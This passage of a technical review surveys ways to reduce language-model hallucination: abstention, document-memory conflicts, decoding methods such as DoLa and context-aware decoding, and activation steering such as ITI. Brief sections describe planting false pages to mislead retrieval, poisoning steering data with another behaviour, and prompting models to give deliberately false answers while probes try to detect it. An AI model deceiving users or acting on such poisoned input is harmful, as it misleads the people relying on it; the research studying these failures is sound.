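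When the context was insufficient, the stronger models were right much more often on the larger question sets, between 35% and 62% of the time. Some questions allow a lucky guess, such as which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the passage contained one of the facts needed and the model had learned the other in training. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers.

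Joren and colleagues instead used a simple statistical model to predict whether an answer was wrong from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, but made no difference in others.

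Documents can also reduce abstention. On the Musique question set, a small Mistral model answered 6.6% of questions correctly without documents and 28.8% with them. Its wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%, because its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%. On HotpotQA, abstentions barely changed and wrong answers fell by 16 points. Accuracy clearly improved on both sets, so measuring it alone would have missed the difference in abstentions and wrong answers.

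### When the document contradicts the model's memory

A context can be sufficient and still be false, which creates a knowledge conflict if the model remembers the right answer.

To test whether a model follows a document or its parametric knowledge, researchers deliberately make the two conflict. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), they first identify a fact in the model's parametric knowledge, for example that Paris is the capital of France. They then give the model a contradictory statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and have it complete a sentence about Paris. "Italy" counts as following the document, "France" as following parametric knowledge, and any other answer as neither.

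*ClashEval* (2024) compared models on questions where either the document or the model's own earlier answer was right, but not both. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Model | Document wrong: followed it | Document wrong: kept own right answer | Document right: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
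| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

When a retrieved document was wrong, GPT-4o abandoned its own correct answer about 60% of the time, twice as often as Claude Opus. The two models accepted correct documents equally often, so Claude Opus was better at telling correct documents from incorrect ones, rather than just less likely to change its answers.

In *ReEval*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran a test similar to ClashEval but scored it the opposite way. They had ChatGPT invent a wrong answer to each of 3,539 questions from Natural Questions and rewrite the supporting passage to match. Because the test measured faithfulness, a model passed if it gave the new answer. Among questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly from the original passage, it followed the altered one 85% of the time. ClashEval would count this as an error whenever GPT-4 had known the right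 answer. The rate isn't directly comparable with ClashEval's, because Yu and colleagues included questions that a model could answer only by reading the passage, with no remembered answer to conflict with it.

A model also tends to follow a document less often when it contradicts a fact the model has learned firmly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models in situations that drew on the remembered answer, such as having the model commit to it before seeing the document. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's popularity cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. For example, a 35% cut in the odds would lower a rate of 80% to about 72%. A Llama model followed the document 84.6% of the time for the facts it had learned least firmly and 53.8% of the time for those it had learned most firmly.

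This tendency is useful when the well-known answer is true, which it usually is. But if a model has firmly learned a popular misconception, the same tendency could lead it to disregard an accurate correction. *Three Regimes* cites earlier experiments in which models given conflicting passages favored the one that matched what they had already learned, so adding a second, accurate source may not correct the error.

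### How much to trust the documents

Simple arithmetic shows why trust in documents can both help and harm. Let m be the chance that the model's remembered answer is right, d the chance that the document's answer is right, and t the share of questions on which the system goes with the document. If the system trusts good and bad documents equally, then:

accuracy = (1 − t)·m + t·d

If the model's memory is right 60% of the time and the documents are right 90% of the time, raising the share of answers taken from the documents from 50% to 90% increases accuracy from 75% to 87%. If only 20% of the documents are right, the same change lowers accuracy from 40% to 24%. Relying more on the documents helps if, and only if, they are right more often than the model's memory, and the size of the gain or loss depends on the gap between the two accuracies. Context-aware decoding, which shifts token probabilities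 towards the document, has the same limitation if it treats true and false documents alike.

Adaptive retrieval improves on a fixed t by estimating m from the subject's popularity. A system can do better still if it follows accurate documents more readily than false ones, as the models in ClashEval did. At the ClashEval rates, if the documents were right in half of the conflicts, Claude Opus would answer 74% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 62%, while a system that always followed the document would get 50%. If the documents were right in 95% of the conflicts, always following them would get 95%, compared with 89% for Claude Opus and 87% for GPT-4o. Always following the document is more accurate than Claude Opus when more than about 86% of the documents are right.

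A cautious model therefore looks worse than a trusting one in a test where nearly all the documents are sound, even if it would be safer on the open web. A search engine's average reliability is also a poor guide to its reliability on any single question, because someone who plants a false page can bring d close to zero for the question they target while barely changing the average.

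## Changing how the next word is chosen

Decoding methods change how software chooses each token from the model's probabilities, whereas retrieval changes the model's input. Decoding methods don't change the weights, so developers can add most of them to a finished model without retraining it. But they can't supply an answer that neither the model nor its input contains.

### Why randomness harms facts

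In the opening example, where Canberra has a probability of 72% and Sydney 27%, sampling often gives the wrong city. Randomness has no obvious benefit when a question has one right answer. Developers use sampling because greedy decoding tends to make longer text repetitive.

A common compromise is nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. The software samples only from the nucleus, which is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The nucleus contains Canberra and Sydney when p is 0.9, but only Canberra when p is 0.7.

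Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how much this randomness reduces factual accuracy. They had five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, continue short prompts, and compared the results with Wikipedia. Their main measure was the share of named entities in a continuation, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant article. After true prompts, the largest model's error rate was 33.3% with nucleus sampling and 20.9% with greedy decoding. The measure is rough, because it counts a correct name as an error if the article omits it, but on 200 continuations its results matched an expert's fact-checking fairly well.

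Their alternative, factual-nucleus sampling, assumes that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow "Samuel Witwer's", but few endings to "Samuel Witwer's father is a" are true. The method therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence proceeds:

pₜ = max(ω, p · λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks, and ω is a floor. The value returns to p at the start of each sentence. With p and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the value falls to 0.53 by the sixth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth.

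The method helps less when an answer opens with the fact. If each word is one token, the city in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" comes sixth, and by then the nucleus contains only Canberra. If the sentence starts with the city, as in "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the nucleus is at its widest and the model will still write Sydney about a quarter of the time.

The table shows results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model when given true prompts. Diversity measures how many different four-word sequences appear across ten continuations of the same prompt, relative to their length.

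| Decoding | Named-entity errors | Repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

Factual-nucleus sampling removed most of the errors that sampling had added, but made the text somewhat less varied. Lowering p for the whole text also reduced errors, but at the same error rate the text was less varied than with factual-nucleus sampling. For short answers, it is simpler to turn sampling off.

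Greedy decoding removes randomness by always choosing the most probable token, but it still leaves many errors. With it, the largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. A decoding method can correct an error like this only by choosing a less probable token.

### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding can make such a choice. It computes two predictions for the next token: a preferred one, and a reference that is worse in some useful way. It then favours tokens that are more probable in the preferred prediction than in the reference. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, gives a general formula for the score of a token w:

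score(w) = a · log p₊(w) − b · log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is the reference, and a and b are weights. The original version, from 2022, used a large model and a small one to try to produce fluent, coherent text. Methods for factuality and faithfulness use other references, such as an early layer of the same model, the same model run without a document, or a copy made to hallucinate.

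Dividing by a very small probability can give an absurd token a high score. Many versions therefore score only tokens that are plausible under the preferred prediction, for example those with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

### DoLa: late layers against early layers

*DoLa* ("decoding by contrasting layers"; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that some facts emerge only in a model's later layers. In the paper's example, when a model has to name the capital of Washington State, Seattle is probable at every layer, while the correct answer, Olympia, becomes more probable towards the final layers. Hu, Lepori and Franke later found a similar pattern in mid-sized models.

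DoLa applies the model's final scoring step to an early layer as well as the last one. A token's score is:

score(w) = log [q_final(w) / q_early(w)]

A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. For each token, the method searches a range of candidate early layers and picks the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. When LLaMA-7B wrote that Wole Soyinka won the Nobel Prize in 1986, its predictions for the name and the year were still changing in the last few layers, while its predictions for words such as "was" and "the" had stopped changing by the middle layers.

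Here is the calculation for the capital of Australia, with invented probabilities. The remaining tokens are all too improbable to pass the cut-off.

| | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Early layer | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ratio, final to early | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| Log ratio | −0.18 | 1.39 |
| Probability under DoLa | 17% | 83% |

Greedy decoding would answer Sydney. DoLa answers Canberra, because Canberra's probability quadrupled between the two layers while Sydney's fell.

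Now suppose the early layer already favours the right answer, giving Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.10, and the final layer gives Canberra 0.50 and Sydney 0.40. Greedy decoding correctly picks Canberra, but DoLa gives Sydney 83% because Sydney's probability rose between the layers while Canberra's fell. Huang points out that such a rise can reflect an increasingly confident mistake as well as a recalled fact. The cut-off prevents this error only when the final layer is confident. If it gave Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.05, Sydney would fall below the threshold of 0.09.

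The method also needs a model whose later layers contain more knowledge than its earlier ones. In Hu, Lepori and Franke's tests, GPT-2 favoured the big city at every layer, so DoLa had no late correction to amplify. Chuang and colleagues had tried DoLa on a version of GPT-2, and its accuracy on the news part of FACTOR, a test of choosing the true continuation of a passage, fell from 41.0% to 22.2%.

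### What DoLa gained

The main experiments used four LLaMA models. A fine-tuned GPT-3 graded their written answers to TruthfulQA, and the share judged both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points with DoLa. The table gives the percentages for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa.

| Model | True | Refused | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
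| LLaMA 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

The 33B model had the biggest gain in the combined score, but it became less truthful. With DoLa, it refused far less often, and some of its new answers were false. For example, its answer to a question about the effects of red shoes changed from "I have no comment" to a claim that red shoes make it harder to hide. DoLa also corrected some errors, such as changing the date of the official signing of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 2, 1776.

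Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR and by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. On school mathematics problems, it fell slightly for the smallest model and rose by 1 to 3 points for the others.

DoLa increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%, because the early layer's output is already available from the same pass through the network. It needs some labelled examples for each kind of task to decide which range of layers to use. The upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA and the lower ones for the other tests. On FACTOR, choosing the layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding for three of the four models.

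### DoLa on newer models

Later comparisons have been less favourable to DoLa. *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports six scores for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, FACTOR and StrategyQA. DoLa scored below greedy decoding on five of them, including one that fell from 63.6 to 47.0.

*DeCoRe* (2024) tested DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, with TruthfulQA's written answers. The model replied "I have no comment" to 44% of the questions with ordinary decoding and to 45% with DoLa. About 60% of its other answers were true and informative with ordinary decoding, and 59% to 60% were with DoLa. *DeCoRe* warns that these percentages cover different sets of questions. Multiplying them by the share of questions answered gives the percentage of all questions that received a true and informative answer, which was 34% with ordinary decoding, 32% to 33% with DoLa, and 36% to 38%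 with the two versions of DeCoRe. The better DeCoRe version beats ordinary decoding by about 4 points, less than the 4.8 points that Sun estimated a comparison on this benchmark could reliably detect.

Both comparisons come from papers that promote a rival method, so the researchers had less reason to tune DoLa carefully. The results still suggest that the 2023 gains on the original LLaMA models don't automatically carry over to chat models. The original models had no chat training, whereas a chat model's developers may already have trained it to avoid popular misconceptions, which leaves less for DoLa to correct.

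Researchers are still revising how to choose the layer. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that contrasting with a single layer promotes some wrong tokens and misses some right ones, so it instead tracks how each token's probability grows across layers. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's formula but selects the layer using the model's attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens.

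### Context-aware decoding: with and without the document

A model sometimes fails to use the document it has been given. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", which was true when its training data was written.

Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model on the question twice, with the document and without it. It then combines the logits:

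new logit = (1 + α) · (logit with document) − α · (logit without document)

The method raises a token's score if the document made that token more probable. The strength α controls how strongly the method favours the document, and setting α to zero turns the method off.

Suppose a document falsely names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and α is 1. Each token's weight is then the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without the document.

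| | Sydney | Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| With the document | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Without the document | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Weight | 1.80 | 0.175 |
| Share of the two-way total | 91% | 9% |

Context-aware decoding raises Sydney's share of the two answers' combined probability from 63% to 91%, which makes the answer more faithful to the document but less likely to be factual. At a strength of 0.5, Sydney's share would be 81%.

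Context-aware decoding can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that, given the same document, the model still assigns Canberra a probability of 0.55 and Sydney 0.40. Greedy decoding would correctly answer Canberra. Context-aware decoding gives Sydney 0.65, because the document doubled Sydney's probability and lowered Canberra's. If the document were right and the model's memory wrong, the same calculation would correct the answer.

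Shi and colleagues tested the method on eight models from four families, which summarized news articles and answered questions with documents. For LLaMA 30B, an automatic score for the factual consistency of summaries rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of articles. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of the models answered "correctly", with ordinary decoding and then with the method at a strength of 1. The original questions and their supporting documents come from Natural Questions. In the altered version, NQ-Swap, the name of a random other entity replaces the right answer in the document.

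| Model | Original document | Altered document |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8 → 32.1 | 16.1 → 36.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

The largest gains were on altered documents, where the answer scored as correct is false, as in the counterfactual part of FaithEval. The gains on the original documents are better evidence of practical value. FLAN-T5, the only one of these models trained to follow instructions, already relied heavily on the documents and had much less to gain. Its training had also included Natural Questions. Current chat models are also trained to follow instructions, so their gains may be closer to FLAN-T5's than to LLaMA's.

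The method needs two predictions for every token, so it costs considerably more computation than DoLa.

### When the document adds nothing

Context-aware decoding can turn a right answer into a wrong one even when the document is accurate. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model had learned the correct answer, Michael Gambon, and the passage supported it. Ordinary decoding produced that answer, but context-aware decoding and two later variants produced Richard Harris, the first actor.

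A likely explanation is that the model already gives Gambon such a high probability that the passage can barely raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gambon has a probability of 0.97 without the passage and 0.85 with it, while Harris rises from 0.01 to 0.12 because the passage mentions the first actor. At a strength of 1, the weights are 0.74 for Gambon and 1.44 for Harris. DoLa does harm in a similar case, because both methods favour words whose probability grows, and the right answer's probability is already too high to grow much. The original formula for context-aware decoding has no plausibility cut-off, but even a cut-off of one tenth would not exclude Harris here.

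Tao and Agrawal tested Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Ministral 3 at 8 billion. They used 900 questions in three equal groups:

- the model already knew the answer, and the passage repeated it
- the model already knew the answer, and the passage offered a tempting wrong detail, such as a nearby year
- the model did not know the answer, and the passage let it answer correctly under ordinary decoding

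Their own method chooses between three ways of predicting each token. If the predictions with and without the passage are similar, and the one without it is confident, the method uses the prediction without the passage. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that one is confident, and a contrastive method if it isn't. This had the best overall accuracy on all three models. The contrastive step was rarely needed, so most of the benefit came from choosing between the two ordinary predictions.

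The test suits the switches well because, in the first two groups, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly and confidently from memory, so ignoring the passage was always right. They also tuned the switches on questions of this kind. The software ignores a passage only when it changes the prediction little, so a false document that shifts the probabilities a lot, like the one about Sydney, would not trigger that safeguard.

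They could not run any of these decoders on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because the company does not give users the full set of logits. Only the developer can apply the contrastive methods to closed models like this one. Under ordinary decoding, all five tested models, including GPT-5.2, answered fewer questions correctly when given misleading passages.

Another variant, contrastive decoding with abstention, lets a model decline to answer. Huang describes mixing logits from three kinds of prompt: one that relies on memory, one that includes the document, and one that asks the model to abstain. The less confident the first two predictions are, the more weight the third receives. This offers little protection against a convincing falsehood, because a document that made the model sure of Sydney would leave little weight for abstention.

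Work on these methods continues. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes a further contrastive decoder for faithfulness to the context.

### Subtracting a model made to hallucinate

*Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called induce-then-contrast decoding. It creates a less factual version of the model and steers the original away from that version's predictions.

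Developers can make the weaker version in two ways, according to *DHI* (2026): by fine-tuning a copy on false statements, or by giving the same model a prompt that encourages it to hallucinate. For each new token, the software computes a prediction from both versions. *HICD* (2025), a later method of the same type, combines them as follows:

score(w) = (1 + α) · log p_original(w) − α · log p_induced(w)

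The formula subtracts token probabilities, so it does not need a list of known falsehoods. Suppose the original model again gives Sydney 0.50 and Canberra 0.40, while the weaker version gives Sydney 0.70 and Canberra 0.10. At a strength of 1, Canberra gets 82% of the probability shared between the two cities. Subtraction helps here because the weaker version makes the original's mistake more strongly.

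If the weaker version had instead learned to answer Melbourne, and gave Sydney and Canberra 0.15 each, the subtraction would not change their order. Sydney would keep 61% of the two answers' combined probability, and the error would remain. The method can correct only errors that the weaker version is more likely to make than the original. Training the weaker version on false statements about capital cities may therefore do little to correct the original's errors about drug doses.

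The contrast also cannot represent missing knowledge. If the original model has not learned when a minor chemist was born, lowering the probability of one wrong date mostly shifts that probability to other wrong dates. Huang warns that the weaker version may also have lost some fluency as well as accuracy. The contrast would then favor fluent wording as well as truth.

Making two predictions for each token raises the running cost, and a fine-tuned copy needs its own training and more memory. Later methods try to reduce the preparation:

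- *DHI* trains the weaker version on factual data with an altered objective, so developers don't need to collect false statements.
- *HICD* scatters the attention of selected parts of the original model.
- *DeCoRe* switches off the parts that retrieve information from earlier in the text.
- *PruneCD* (2025) removes some of the model's layers.

Each choice of what to subtract targets a different kind of error. A version of the model that can't retrieve earlier text is likely to misread a document, so subtracting its predictions should help most with faithfulness. It may help less with factual errors, since both versions may make the same ones.

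### How much rests on multiple choice

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from tests in which the model writes nothing, such as TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version and FACTOR. In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) use both to test a training method and describe them as "widely employed" in research on hallucination. *LayerCake* reuses an earlier decoder's testing procedure, which included both. Reusing tests carries their weaknesses over to the evaluation of each new method.

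DoLa's gains on TruthfulQA depended heavily on which score was used. On MC2, which measures the share of probability the model gives to true answers, the reported gains were 13 to 23 points. On MC1, which measures only whether the model ranks the best true answer first, the smallest LLaMA model gained 6.6 points, but the other three models' scores changed by between −1.2 and +0.6 points.

Part of the MC2 gain also depended on an unusual choice in the calculation. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax for this test only, because the score was higher without it, and disclosed this in an appendix. For LLaMA 7B, MC2 was 40.6% with ordinary decoding, 52.2% with DoLa and the softmax, and 63.8% with DoLa and no softmax. Half of the reported gain for that model therefore came from leaving out a step that DoLa uses when it generates text. Even the remaining gain of almost 12 points is hard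 to attribute to knowledge, because TruthfulQA contains surface cues, such as the negations that open many true answers.

The evidence for context-aware decoding depends much less on TruthfulQA, because the main tests had models write summaries and answers. Its weakness is that it relies on altered documents, where the scoring rewards false answers.

Kim and colleagues' re-test gives some evidence from closed-book questions unrelated to popular myths. It included ActLCD, from *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), which builds on DoLa, and a second method that acts while the model runs. On questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the two methods flagged many errors but corrected few, and they corrected almost no confabulations, the errors that persisted under every rephrasing. The second method chooses from a supplied list of candidate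 answers, which may partly explain even its small success.

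## Steering a model's internal activations

Activation steering intervenes before decoding by changing the activations, the lists of numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The idea grew out of evidence that a simple classifier can often tell true statements from false ones using these numbers.

### Probing for truth

Researchers call such a classifier a probe. To train one, they run the model on statements with known labels, record its activations at one point, usually the last token, and fit a list of weights w:

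p(true) = sigmoid(w · a)

Here a is the list of recorded activations, w · a is its dot product with the weights, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. Training changes the probe but not the language model.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) probed the attention heads of LLaMA-7B, which has several in each layer and 1,024 in total. The researchers ran the model on 5,918 pairs of TruthfulQA questions and reference answers, trained one probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs, and tested the probes on the rest. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best, on a head in the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time.

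Li and colleagues report a 40-point gap between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, and suggest that the model "knows" more than it tells. The comparison favors the probe, which would be right half the time by guessing and only has to classify an answer that someone else wrote, while the model has to produce one. Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from the surface cues that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA's answers.

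Even a perfect probe would only show that the activations contain the information. The model might not use it when choosing words. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

### Inference-Time Intervention, step by step

Li and colleagues' method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), works as follows:

1. Collect questions with answers labelled true or false.
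2. Train a probe on every attention head and keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true ones, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the head's direction, θ.
4. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction.
5. While the model writes, add the direction to the head's output at every token, at a chosen strength α.

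If we leave out the rest of the layer, the formula is:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σ Qₕ (aₕ + α · σₕ · θₕ), summed over the heads h in layer l

Here xₗ is the model's running state at layer l, aₕ is the normal output of head h, and Qₕ converts that output to the size of the running state. For heads outside the top K, θₕ is zero. On LLaMA-7B, the researchers used 48 heads and a strength of 15, so the output of each chosen head shifts by 15 times its usual spread along the direction. The added vector is the same for every question, so developers can store it in the model and add almost no computation when the model runs.

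The table shows percentages on TruthfulQA before and after ITI. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B with extra training to follow instructions. The LLaMA results use directions found from 5% of the questions, and the other two use directions found from half.

| Model | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 25.7 → 25.9 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
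| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

ITI produced large gains on written answers but only small ones on multiple choice. For LLaMA-7B, putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, higher than ITI alone, and using both methods gave 51.4%.

As the strength rises, the model gives more true answers but also replies "I have no comment" more often, so the combined score rises and then falls. Vicuna's figures imply that its informativeness dropped from about 93% to 84%. Multiplying the truthfulness and informativeness rates doesn't fully correct for refusals. A model that declined half the questions and answered the other half falsely would score 25%, although none of its answers would be both true and informative.

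Li and colleagues also tried the probe's own weights as the steering direction. On LLaMA-7B, this gave a combined score of 34.8%, compared with 42.3% for the difference between averages and 31.2% for a random direction. The direction the probe used to separate true from false answers was therefore not the best one for steering.

Applying the TruthfulQA directions to other tests without adjusting them raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. All three tests were multiple-choice, so the results don't show whether ITI improves written answers outside TruthfulQA.

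### What later methods changed

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ITI with several successors on six chat models. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) takes the difference between the average activations for true and false answers and adds it to a whole layer. Spectral editing of activations (SEA) filters the activations, keeping the parts associated with true answers and removing those associated with false ones. The paper's own method, also called IDEEA, sorts the activations of true and false answers into clusters, pairs the clusters, and picks the direction that best fits each input. The table gives combined scores for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA, in percent, and includes one of IDEEA's two versions.

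| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

IDEEA's average relative gain was 34%, compared with 17% for SEA, but much of that lead comes from the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B. Without that model, the averages are 20% for IDEEA and 21% for SEA.

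Before any steering, 82% to 94% of these models' answers were already truthful, so much of the improvement came from answers becoming more informative. With IDEEA, Llama 2 7B's truthfulness fell from 93.7% to 92.9%, while its informativeness rose from 63.0% to 84.8%. ITI raised the same model's truthfulness to 95.7% but lowered its informativeness to 54.9%.

Other methods vary the steering strength. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that ITI steers every answer with the same strength, which can make correct answers wrong. Its own method sets the strength case by case and does not steer answers it classifies as correct. When the researchers fixed the strength, the MC1 multiple-choice score fell from 48.7% to 43.0%, but the combined score for written answers rose from 80.6% to 82.1%. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026)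 uses control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on target, and reports a gain of about 17% in Llama-3-8B's combined score, with informativeness above 96%.

It is less clear how well ITI itself works on newer models. *REAL* (2025) found that it failed on Qwen and Llama 3.1 models, probably because their attention heads share some computation, and proposed another way to choose heads. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a combined score of 32.1%. Wang and colleagues report 75.2% for the same model with plain ITI, so the two tests must differ in more than the steering method.

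### Directions that push the wrong way

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports directions that detect a trait well but suppress it when added to a model's activations. The experiments covered five traits, including truthfulness, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In one Qwen attention head, the direction distinguished wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, yet adding it made such answers less likely. ITI chooses heads by how well they detect a trait, so it can include heads where steering works against the intended change.

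The researchers find these heads without generating any text by steering one head and checking whether the later heads' activations move towards or away from the trait. This check correctly classified 82% of 90 directions. When the researchers reversed the sign wherever the check indicated they should, ITI improved in 27 of 30 comparisons. In one of the exceptions, which concerned truthfulness, plain ITI raised Qwen's score from 0.83 to 0.91, while the corrected version raised it only to 0.86.

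### Errors in the steering data

A direction also depends on the labelled examples used to compute it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted these examples and tested steering in three small open models on six behaviours, such as power-seeking. They did not test truthfulness, but they computed directions as ITI does, from the difference between averages. Steering mostly still worked when up to 10% to 20% of the data was corrupted, and replacing examples with random text did little harm even at higher levels.

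Swapping the labels on a random share p of the pairs has a simple effect on the difference between averages:

corrupted difference ≈ (1 − 2p) × original difference

Swapping 20% of the labels shrinks the vector to 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% shrinks it to 20%, but its direction stays roughly the same. ITI rescales its directions to a fixed length, so random label errors should affect it less.

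An attacker can do more damage by inserting examples of a different behaviour. These turn the vector towards that behaviour, which can weaken the intended effect of steering and add an unwanted one. Anderson and colleagues countered this with a more robust method of averaging that gives less weight to examples far from the rest. It removed most of the harm, but was less reliable when the inserted behaviour closely resembled the original.

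Truthfulness data can be flawed even when no attacker has tampered with it. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of a model's components, relied on another language model to label answers as truthful. Its edits raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 40.3% to 53.1% with labels from one judge model, and to 50.6% with labels from another. TruthfulQA's true answers are also more likely to open with a negation, so a direction computed from them may partly push the model towards saying "no".

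### Instructions to deceive

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined how instructions change a model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct marked factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The truthful prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment. The neutral prompt asked only for an assessment. The deceptive prompt described a dishonest assistant and asked for an incorrect assessment, which both models often gave.

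For each prompt, the researchers trained separate probes at every layer to predict the answer the prompt called for. At layer 16 of Llama, the better of two probe types was right 83% of the time under the truthful prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. At layer 21 of Gemma, the figures were 83%, 85% and 84%. Probes trained on simple statements and their negations also generalized to statements joined by "and" or "or" and to more varied claims, though less evenly in Gemma.

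Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to locate the change. These are separate networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features at every layer, while the deceptive prompt produced sharply different ones between layers 10 and 16 of 32. In Gemma, the gap was widest at layer 21 of 42. Some of this difference may come from the prompts' wording.

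Long and colleagues infer that the models retain the facts and switch the answer in later layers. Their probes can't establish this, because they trained a separate probe for each prompt to predict the answer the model was told to give. A successful probe under the deceptive prompt may only be detecting the word that the model is about to write. The researchers also did not alter the activations to test what caused the answer.

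A direction learned from ordinary prompts could represent either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two usually match. If it represents the answer the model is about to give, adding it under a deceptive prompt could make the falsehood more likely, because the two answers are then opposites.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary probes carry over to such a prompt. They placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and counted the true statements as the lies, since the user would expect falsehoods. With these reversed labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUC near 1. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, close to the 0.5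 expected by chance.

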